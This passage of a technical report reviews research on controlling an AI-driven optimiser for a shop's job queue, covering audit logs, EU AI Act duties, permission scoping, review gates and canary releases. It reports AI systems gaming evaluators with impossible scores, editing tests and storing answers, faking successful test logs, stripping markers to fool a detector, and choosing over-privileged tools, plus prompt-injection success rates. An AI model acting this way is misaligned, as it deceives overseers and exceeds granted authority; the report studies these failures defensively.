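Where the shop does need such data, it can encrypt the details separately and keep only their hash in the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, every event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Destroying an event's key makes its details unreadable and leaves the chain valid. The shop would also have to destroy or replace the batch's shared key, because each event's key is derived from it and could be recreated. The researchers don't claim that this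 satisfies the EU's data protection law, which may also apply to the names and times that remain readable. Hashing doesn't reliably hide simple data either, since anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

Storage and speed are minor concerns for the execution service. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a protected record took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain one, so a year of half-hourly changes would take about 9 megabytes. Each protected record typically added about 48 millionths of a second. Recording the search side takes much more space. The outside record that Dai and colleagues kept was 2.78 times the size of the harness logs it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

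Signing can cause delays in busier systems. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that if a service signs each record before acting, requests have to wait for one another. Signing later is faster, but somebody could alter the record undetected before it is signed. With one change every half hour, the shop has time to sign each record before acting.

As with deleted volumes, the shop must keep records longer than faults take to appear. Deleting old entries from a chain normally looks like tampering. Crosby and Wallach solve this by marking important records and carrying the mark up the tree, so the shop can delete unmarked records and still prove that it kept every marked one.

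An audit trail helps only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that someone who knows nobody will examine an entry can alter it freely. Automated checks can also fail unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu's verification program reported itself ready for 50 days while verifying nothing. To guard against this, the shop could make a harmless change directly on a test queue each month, without an audit record, and confirm that the reconciliation reports it.

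People also need to find the right entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the relevant safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on a dedicated field returned only the correct one. The researchers created both the failures and the searches, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

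Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the text adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use such systems to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

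Many internal optimisers will remain outside these rules because the duties depend on what a system is for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the Annex III areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. Tuning an online shop's job queue is not among them, even if a mistake could cost the shop a lot of money. An optimiser for an electricity network would need closer examination. The shop's search would too if it were used to assign shifts to warehouse staff, since that could count as a use in employment.

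## Experiments on gamed scores and excess permissions

The controls described so far matter most if searches exploit weak evaluators and AI agents use permissions they don't need. Researchers have observed both, mostly with artificial tasks and simulated tools, but how often they occur depends heavily on the model, the task and the test setup.

### Impossible scores in circle packing

Ishibashi and colleagues at the technology company NEC searched for ways to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to write each candidate. The agent is an LLM that can read files, edit them and run programs in its own working copy before it submits anything. In some runs, a second AI agent read every scored candidate and judged whether it solved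 the problem or exploited the evaluator. Vesper did not use candidates flagged as exploits as parents of new ones.

The experiment compared two OpenAI models, with and without this detector, and with and without access to a history of earlier attempts. Each condition had two runs with the same budget of 40 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

| Model | Detector | History | Candidates per run | Flagged | Highest score recorded | Best valid score |
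|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.631 | 2.631 |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| Stronger | No | Yes | 742 | – | Above 10¹⁰ | 2.636 |
| Stronger | No | No | 452 | – | Above 10¹⁰ | 2.636 |
| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.612 | 2.612 |
| Weaker | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.627 | 2.627 |
| Weaker | No | Yes | 90 | – | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| Weaker | No | No | 110 | – | 2.636 | 2.636 |

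Scores above ten billion can't be genuine. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, the area of the square, and for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. Even if equal circles could fill the whole square, each radius would be about 0.111 and the sum would be about 2.88. A program that automatically released the highest-scoring candidate would have released an exploit.

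The researchers later discarded every score above 3, which was enough to recover good valid results from the unchecked runs. The shop could set a similar cutoff, since 20 workers can't finish more than 20 one-second jobs per second. But this would catch only impossible scores, so it would miss the retry limit of zero, whose score of 15.7 was possible and correctly measured.

The detector also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with it. With the detector, that model's best valid score was the same when the history was left out and slightly lower when it was included. These scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the detector improved the model's results. The detector's clearer benefit was that no impossible score ranked first.

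### Does a more capable model game more?

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they tested two models from one company on one task, with two runs per condition. Results can differ considerably between runs of the same search. When Cheng and colleagues ran one search for cheaper data transfers three times, the average cost of the solutions was 927, with a spread of 171 either side.

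The detector is another weakness, because it ran on the weaker of the two models and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts. It might have missed subtle exploits or flagged legitimate candidates. The weaker model recorded no impossible scores even without the detector, which gives some independent support to the finding that it didn't game its scores. But an exploit that raised the score only slightly would have looked like ordinary progress.

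The agents' access to files may matter as much as the model. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran the stronger model in OpenEvolve, where it returned code in a single reply and could not explore files or run programs. In runs without a detector, it produced about 1,510 candidates per run, and the highest score, 2.541, was valid. In Vesper, the starting files included the evaluation code as well as the algorithm, and agents could edit anything in their working copies. The two systems differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't report how many exploits relied on file access. Still, the comparison is a reason for the shop to keep its evaluator where the search can't edit it.

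*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), by contrast, found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models gamed tests less. It gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. There was no clear trend over time across all companies. The researchers caution that better models solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly, so gaming may move to harder tasks.

The two results are compatible. A model that can solve a contest problem gains little by gaming its tests, but in an open-ended search a higher score is always better. Near the best known packing, legitimate improvements are tiny, so an exploit may be the only way to raise the score by much.

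### What tests and AI judges catch

*EvilGenie* also compares ways of detecting gaming. Each agent received a problem, a set of tests and the script that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They expected a program to fail these hidden tests if it only stored the answers to the visible ones.

Hidden tests did little to help detect gamed solutions. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every hidden test using shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. Some attempts to store answers failed the visible tests, so a filter that checked only passing programs would have missed them.

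AI judges that read the code did better. On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 missed no known gaming and raised one false alarm, and two older models made no mistakes. But people had confirmed only 12 cases of gaming, about four of them on problems with clear rules. The researchers also didn't check every solution that the automated methods passed, so they may have missed some cases. They cite other work in which AI judges did much worse on large codebases than on contest problems.

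Most of the confirmed gaming occurred on nine problems with faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex stored answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Rejecting honest solutions therefore seems to encourage gaming, so the shop should check that its tests accept good settings as well as reject bad ones.

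Even a fairly accurate judge can let a gamed candidate win an automated search. Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 confirmed cases, or one in six. If Vesper's detector missed the same share, the 26 candidates it flagged in an average run of 338 would imply about 31 exploits, five of them undetected. Those five would compete with the legitimate candidates, and one with an inflated score could win. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the search selects for the detector's mistakes as well as the evaluator's.

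### False results outside the benchmarks

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a search that wrote programs for graphics processors. The company claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside users discovered a problem when they ran their own tests on some of the programs and could not reproduce the gains. Sakana then acknowledged that its search had exploited a flaw in the company's evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check, and withdrew the affected claims.

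The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper, also from 2025, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and is scored on programming tasks. In one case, the agent produced a log showing successful tests that it had never run. It later treated the false log as evidence that the code worked. The researchers then set the system to reduce such false reports and used a detector to score each version. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on. The shop should therefore keep both the audit trail and any program that checks for false reports out of the search's reach.

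Gaming can also distort measurements of the models themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when METR counted attempts with detected cheating as failures, to more than 270 hours, when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust.

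### Agents that pick more powerful tools than they need

Excess permissions raise a separate question from whether a search games its score, because an agent can complete a task honestly while holding far more permissions than the task requires.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 scenarios to test whether agents use more powerful tools than they need. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. In one, an agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools follow the normal personnel procedure, and three more powerful ones bypass it, for example by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately.

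In more than 30% of scenarios, each of six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

This is relevant to the shop's execution service if anyone puts an LLM in it. If the queue did not respond, the model might switch from the narrow command for changing settings to an administrator's command. The service could not run that command without the administrator's credential.

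### Elastic least privilege

Agents that do many kinds of work need different permissions at different times. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow more for short periods. The owner limits what the agent can borrow. Each borrowed permission uses part of a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see how much it would use before choosing a tool. When the budget runs out, the service that issues credentials withdraws all borrowed permissions.

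The price per minute is the total weight of the borrowed permissions times a multiplier. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier rises as the agent gets closer to having all three parts of a forbidden combination: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three parts already present, so one part gives 1.5 and two give 3. The service refuses any request that would complete the combination, however large the budget.

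When a coding agent has read comments from the public, which count as untrusted text, the charge for borrowing permission to read public code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. The charge for permission to both read and write it is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing publicly adds a second part of the forbidden combination. An agent that keeps both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. In the paper's illustration, an agent uses 93 if it reads first, borrows write access only when it has a repair, and returns both permissions afterwards. Repeated requests also raise the rate, which adds slightly to the second total.

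In a second illustration, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The service blocks the agent from publishing, but the agent still gains access to eight private code repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The budget limits how much access the agent can hold and for how long, but it doesn't limit the harm the agent can do in that time. The authors chose the settings for these illustrations themselves and say the simulation is not an empirical result.

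### Do visible prices change what agents do?

Parkinson and Mustafa, with others, tested one part of the proposal on the same 544 scenarios. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran eight models under five conditions:

- no information about permissions
- a label on each tool giving its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10
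- an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure
- both the labels and the instruction
- labels of the same format that gave only typical response times.

Agents could use any tool and had no budget limit. The table gives results for the five larger models. "Too early" means the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. "Safely finished" means it completed the task without using any powerful tool.

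| Model | Too early: no information | Too early: labels | Too early: both | Safely finished: no information | Safely finished: labels | Safely finished: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
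| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5, given no permission information, got an error and immediately switched to a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error each time, and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. The response-time labels did not reduce early use of powerful tools for any model, so the content of the permission labels mattered.

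Labels and instruction together lowered task completion by about five percentage points on Kimi and Qwen3.5 but raised it by 15 points on DeepSeek. Labels alone cut completion from 82% to 45% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that often responded to errors by calling tools that didn't exist. Without information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 20% of tasks, mainly because it tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the errors. This counts as a failure in the test, but the shop might prefer it for changes to a live queue.

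The scenarios favored the instruction, which told agents to retry, because a retry always worked. In a long outage, retrying would not help, and the agent would have to choose between stopping and using broader permissions. The experiment also leaves open whether an enforced budget would work better than visible prices, which the original proposal names as the next comparison to make.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained agents by rewarding them for using less authority. In a study of 400 tasks, this reduced events with excess authority by 7 percentage points. They regard this training as an addition to permission checks and isolated environments, not a replacement.

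Restraint is less dependable when someone is trying to manipulate the agent. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) inserted malicious instructions into 500 test cases for each of four models and two ways of running an agent. The attacks succeeded in 91% of cases on average when the agents chose each step as they went, and in 79% when they planned first. Because the attacks were carefully crafted, these rates apply to determined attackers rather than ordinary work, but they are still a strong reason to enforce limits outside the model.

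### Granting permissions task by task

Companies usually grant permissions by role, so an agent in the finance department gets every permission that finance work might require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a narrower approach. Before an agent starts, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs. The agent receives only the predicted permissions that its department is also allowed to hold.

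Noyan used 600 invented office tasks from six departments, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Each of the 15 permissions had a risk weight from 1 to 3, for a total of 31. The baseline gave every task all 15 permissions. Role limits cut the average weight per task by 27.9%, to 22.4. Role limits and the classifier together cut it by 84.4%, to 4.9.

Those percentages count every permission removed, including ones the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding role limits to the classifier improved the result by 0.2 points, and that entire gain came from withholding permissions that two tasks required. The figures therefore have to be read together with the errors:

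| Error | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lacked a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks that received a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

With 100 test tasks, the true value of the 21% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Noyan had set two conditions in advance for a usable system. It should deny a needed permission to fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be correct, averaged across permission types. No setting of either model met both conditions.

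A third layer removed dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. It made no difference while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, it reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% by weight, but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair and failed because the department held both. Noyan suggests checking such pairs when an agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

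No agent carried out the tasks, so the study can't show how many would have failed. An agent missing a permission might ask for it or finish the task another way. All the task descriptions were also harmless, but an attacker could write one that causes the classifier to grant too many permissions.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested an agent in only 96 runs of one small model, comparing broad permissions with permissions fixed for each task. One comparison found a difference in task success of −8.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −50 to +25, so the effect could be a severe loss or a substantial gain. In an earlier pilot, the agent made a legitimate payment twice while staying within its narrow permissions, so the shop would need idempotency keys even with narrow permissions.

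The shop's search always performs the same task, so no model has to predict its few permissions from a description. This avoids much of the difficulty with Noyan's classifier.

### From laboratory rates to production

The published rates differ too much to serve as forecasts, even for one model. GPT-5 stored answers in 0.7% of *EvilGenie*'s clear problems and 44% of the nine faulty ones. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR study of longer tasks in which GPT-5 gamed 2.3% of attempts. On the tool-choice scenarios, Yang and colleagues measured early use of powerful tools at 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Parkinson and colleagues ran a model of the same name differently on the same scenarios and measured 12.9%. Adding the irrelevant response-time labels raised DeepSeek's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%.

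Like the tests of lost replies, these experiments make failures far more common than normal. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool too early in 56.6% of scenarios when every ordinary tool failed at first, and in 8.1% when no tool failed. If such failures affected one real task in 100, and nothing else differed, the overall rate would be 0.01 × 56.6% + 0.99 × 8.1%, or about 8.6%. A company can make this adjustment only if it knows how often its tools fail.

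In an automated search, the share of candidates that game the evaluator can differ from the share of released changes that do. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and proposes the one with the highest score. If only one candidate games the evaluator, the rate is 0.1%, but that candidate could still be the one proposed. In a different search, a sixth of all candidates might game the evaluator, yet the rate among released changes would be zero if reviewers rejected every exploit.

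Laboratory rates also don't measure how much harm a command would do in production. A simulated database has no customers, so an unnecessary administrator's command counts the same whether it would have been harmless or exposed every order. The shop would have to estimate the harm separately, as it did for the failure of its payment provider.

The shop can measure some rates itself. Before enforcing a new permission limit, it could log the actions the limit would have refused, as Noyan suggests, and count how many were legitimate. The old permissions would stay in force during the trial, so it should be short. To estimate how often candidates game the score, engineers could read a random sample of candidates as well as the winners. If they read 300 independently chosen candidates and found no exploits, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of candidates contained an exploit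 they could recognise.

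## Review gates: what human reviewers, AI reviewers and trial releases catch

The execution service can confirm that the duty engineer approved a change, but not whether the approval was wise. The settings that overloaded the shop's stock database had passed every check. Review gates are meant to catch such mistakes, and several in a row work better than one if they miss different mistakes.

### A gate in four stages

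Suppose the search proposes those settings again, with 28 workers instead of 20 and a shorter cache lifetime. A full gate would take them through these stages:

1. The evaluator's maintainers test the settings on recordings the search has never used, and check fixed rules, such as that every job eventually succeeds.
2. The duty engineer reviews the change, its predicted effect on every connected system, and the way back to the old settings.
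3. In a canary release, the new settings handle 5% of live jobs while staff compare the results with the other 95%.
4. The execution service extends the settings to all jobs in steps, or rolls them back.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Lucky scores, settings that suit only the search's recordings, broken rules | Anything the test copy leaves out |
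| Human review | Missing requirements, bad timing, conflicts with promises to suppliers | Subtle faults in long changes, and more of everything as attention fades |
| Canary release | Differences between the test copy and real customers or suppliers | Rare failures, slow harm, problems that appear only at full load |
| Wider release in steps | Problems that grow with load | Harm that nobody is measuring |

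The automatic checks would miss the database problem because the test copy uses a stand-in for the database. A canary might miss it too. The new settings make the database load 2.1 times as large, so using them for 5% of jobs would raise the total load by only 5.5%, which could be mistaken for a normal busy afternoon. The duty engineer has the best chance of stopping the change early, but only if the predicted effect includes the load on the database.

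The canary handles real refunds, so running it is already a live action. The engineer has to approve the exact candidate before it runs.

### Tests on data the search never saw

Fresh recordings correct for luck, as retesting did when it cut the winner's score from 7.2 points to 1.6. They stay fresh only while the search gets no feedback from them. If the shop keeps sending back the list of candidates that failed, the search will start to favour candidates that pass, and it can then exploit flaws in the gate as it can in the original evaluator.

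Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of the user. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked on.

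A small test set will usually miss rare faults, even if the tests are fresh. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 69 versions of a program for missile-defence decisions. They kept the 48 that passed all 200 random tests, then ran a million more, which these programs failed an average of 387 times each. A program that fails that often has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests.

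### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, even when other evidence contradicts it. Either can lead a named approver to approve requests without properly checking them.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic, whose earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and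 about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

That decline is good evidence of fatigue, but the 13.6% may not apply to the shop. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, while the duty engineer would be protecting a system she is responsible for. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

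The experiment doesn't isolate automation bias, because Anthropic reports no comparison group that received the same commands from a human colleague. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a more relevant controlled study, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. However, writing code is a different task from approving someone else's change. Ghanem also argues that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view no longer gives an independent opinion. The shop can allow for this with little extra work by having the engineer record a provisional decision before the AI reviewer's comments appear.

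### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. The planted commands support this, but the 97% figure alone does not, because most requests may deserve approval.

A reviewer can approve fewer requests and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those five and approves 99.5%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random approves 97%, but will probably miss all five.

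The share of bad requests that a reviewer catches is more informative, and the shop can measure it by planting bad requests. The duty engineer would occasionally receive a proposal with a known fault, such as a retry limit of zero. The execution service would refuse this proposal even if she approved it. Planted faults need to vary, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

People also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Still, a plan lets the reviewer make one decision about something she understands, instead of fifty about fragments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends a short summary with the details available underneath, a way to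 check the summary against the raw data, and a display that draws attention to the riskiest part, which in the shop's proposal is the doubled load on the database.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline.

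The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If people also reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (from 11% of 1 to 32% of 3.1).

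He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, and they warn that it is weak evidence of quality. If reviewers become more lenient, or software replaces them, worse code can merge at the same rate.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because lax review should lead to more of them. Their share stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. If the shop had merged a retry limit of zero, nobody would have reverted it until customers asked about their refunds. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. They also found some signs of careful review. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than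 comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before coding agents arrived. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so much of it may come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review.

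### Why two AI reviewers are worth less than two people

When human reviewers can't keep up, the obvious step is to add an AI reviewer, and a second one costs little more. Many companies already require two people to approve a sensitive action. Gekker and colleagues argue that this safeguard weakens if AI agents take both roles. Two people bring different knowledge and tend to make different mistakes, whereas agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same malicious input. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that if agents can approve one another's requests, the rule becomes self-approval.

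The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of bad changes, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Independent reviewers have r = 0, so they jointly miss 1% of bad changes. With r = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, which raises the joint miss rate to 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad changes, the first reviewer misses 100. A second reviewer would catch 90 of those if independent, but only 45 if r = 0.5.

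A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A separate group of ten judges, five smaller models each run with two different prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent votes.

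Buying the second reviewer from another company may not help. Among the leading models, Hossain and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer but, like Hossain and colleagues, found that accurate models share more of their errors. A weaker model can therefore be the better partner. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between leading and smaller models was only 0.07. If a reviewer misses 8% of bad changes, adding an equally good reviewer at a correlation of 0.56 would leave 4.8% missed by both. Adding a much weaker one that misses 34%, at a correlation of 0.07, would leave 3.6%. However, the weaker reviewer would also reject more good changes, and choosing between answers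 is a different task from reviewing a production change. The shop would need to test the pairing on its own proposals.

### Shared errors don't make a second check useless

People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with their coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

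Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average fell from 387 failures per million to 131, and about two thirds of the groups had no failures.

An AI checker also helped in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which tested six AI agents. Adding fixed rules and an AI checker to permission limits reduced high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the analysis left out. Adding only the rules gave a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance. For two of the agents, the researchers then replaced the checker with a larger model from another company, which did no better. One of those agents had originally used its own model as the checker. Replacing it changed that agent's error rate by −2.1 points (uncertainty interval −10.0 to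 +5.9), so the test was too small to show how much self-checking raises an agent's error rate.

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even an imperfect AI checker is valuable if its errors differ from human lapses of attention. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, leaving 110 that both missed. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 100, so the errors overlapped only slightly more than by chance. The testers alone caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier alone caught 89.0%. Together they caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, because inattentive reviewers contribute little even when their errors are independent.

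Checks that work differently from a language model are more independent of it than a second model is. Ghanem points to deterministic tools and mathematical proofs, which don't share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover. For example, a rule that rejects any retry limit below two will catch every candidate with such a limit, however persuasive the search's explanation is. A person still has to decide whether the rule is right, because no tool can.

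Ghanem also proposes a way to measure whether a reviewer shares blind spots with the system it reviews. The measure compares how often the reviewer misses the search's own faults with how often it misses faults that people planted independently. If the reviewer misses 20% of the search's faults and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, which indicates shared blind spots. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The claim that models that write, defend and attack software all fail together is still a hypothesis, as Ghanem acknowledges.

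### What a canary release can prove

A canary tests a change on real customers and suppliers, which a recording cannot do. If n independent requests produce no failures, we can conclude only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n requests, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each request fails with probability p. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 requests, the limit on p is 0.03%.

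| Canary jobs without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to | Failed jobs a day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,240 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 324 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 32 |

The last column assumes that the shop's queue handles 12.5 jobs a second all day, which is 1.08 million jobs a day. At that rate, a canary that gets 5% of the jobs needs about four and a half hours to reach 10,000 jobs and nearly two days to reach 100,000. Both trials would outlast the shop's two-hour approvals, so the duty engineer would have to approve a longer trial or approve the wider release separately.

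Most queues already have some failures, which makes small changes in the failure rate harder to see. If 1% of jobs normally fail, 10,000 canary jobs will produce about 100 failures, and any count from 80 to 120 would be normal. A rise to 1.1% would add ten failures and go unnoticed.

The rule also assumes that the requests are independent and resemble future ones. If the canary handles 10,000 jobs on a quiet afternoon, those jobs provide no information about how the new version would handle a payment provider failure. For that risk, they are closer to one observation than to 10,000, because they all ran under the same conditions.

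Slow harms go undetected for a similar reason. A program that leaks a little memory with each job may crash after nine days, and a customer may not notice a missing refund until the next bank statement. Sending a larger share of traffic to the canary won't reveal these problems in an afternoon. The shop can run the canary for longer, or look for early signs such as rising memory use.

A canary can also have the same flaw as the evaluator. With a retry limit of zero, a canary of 10,000 jobs would lose about 300 refunds, but it would look like a success if staff compared only the number of jobs leaving the queue per second. Before the canary starts, staff should choose the measurements and the threshold for rollback. At least one measurement should be something the search wasn't trying to improve, such as refunds paid compared with refunds owed.

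### Approving every action or approving by risk

Requiring a person to approve every action is simple and in theory leaves no gaps, but the long runs of requests wear reviewers out. Parkinson and colleagues expect worn-out users to grant broad permissions just to get on with their work. Under risk-based approval, a person reviews only some changes, and fixed limits or a classifier handle the others.

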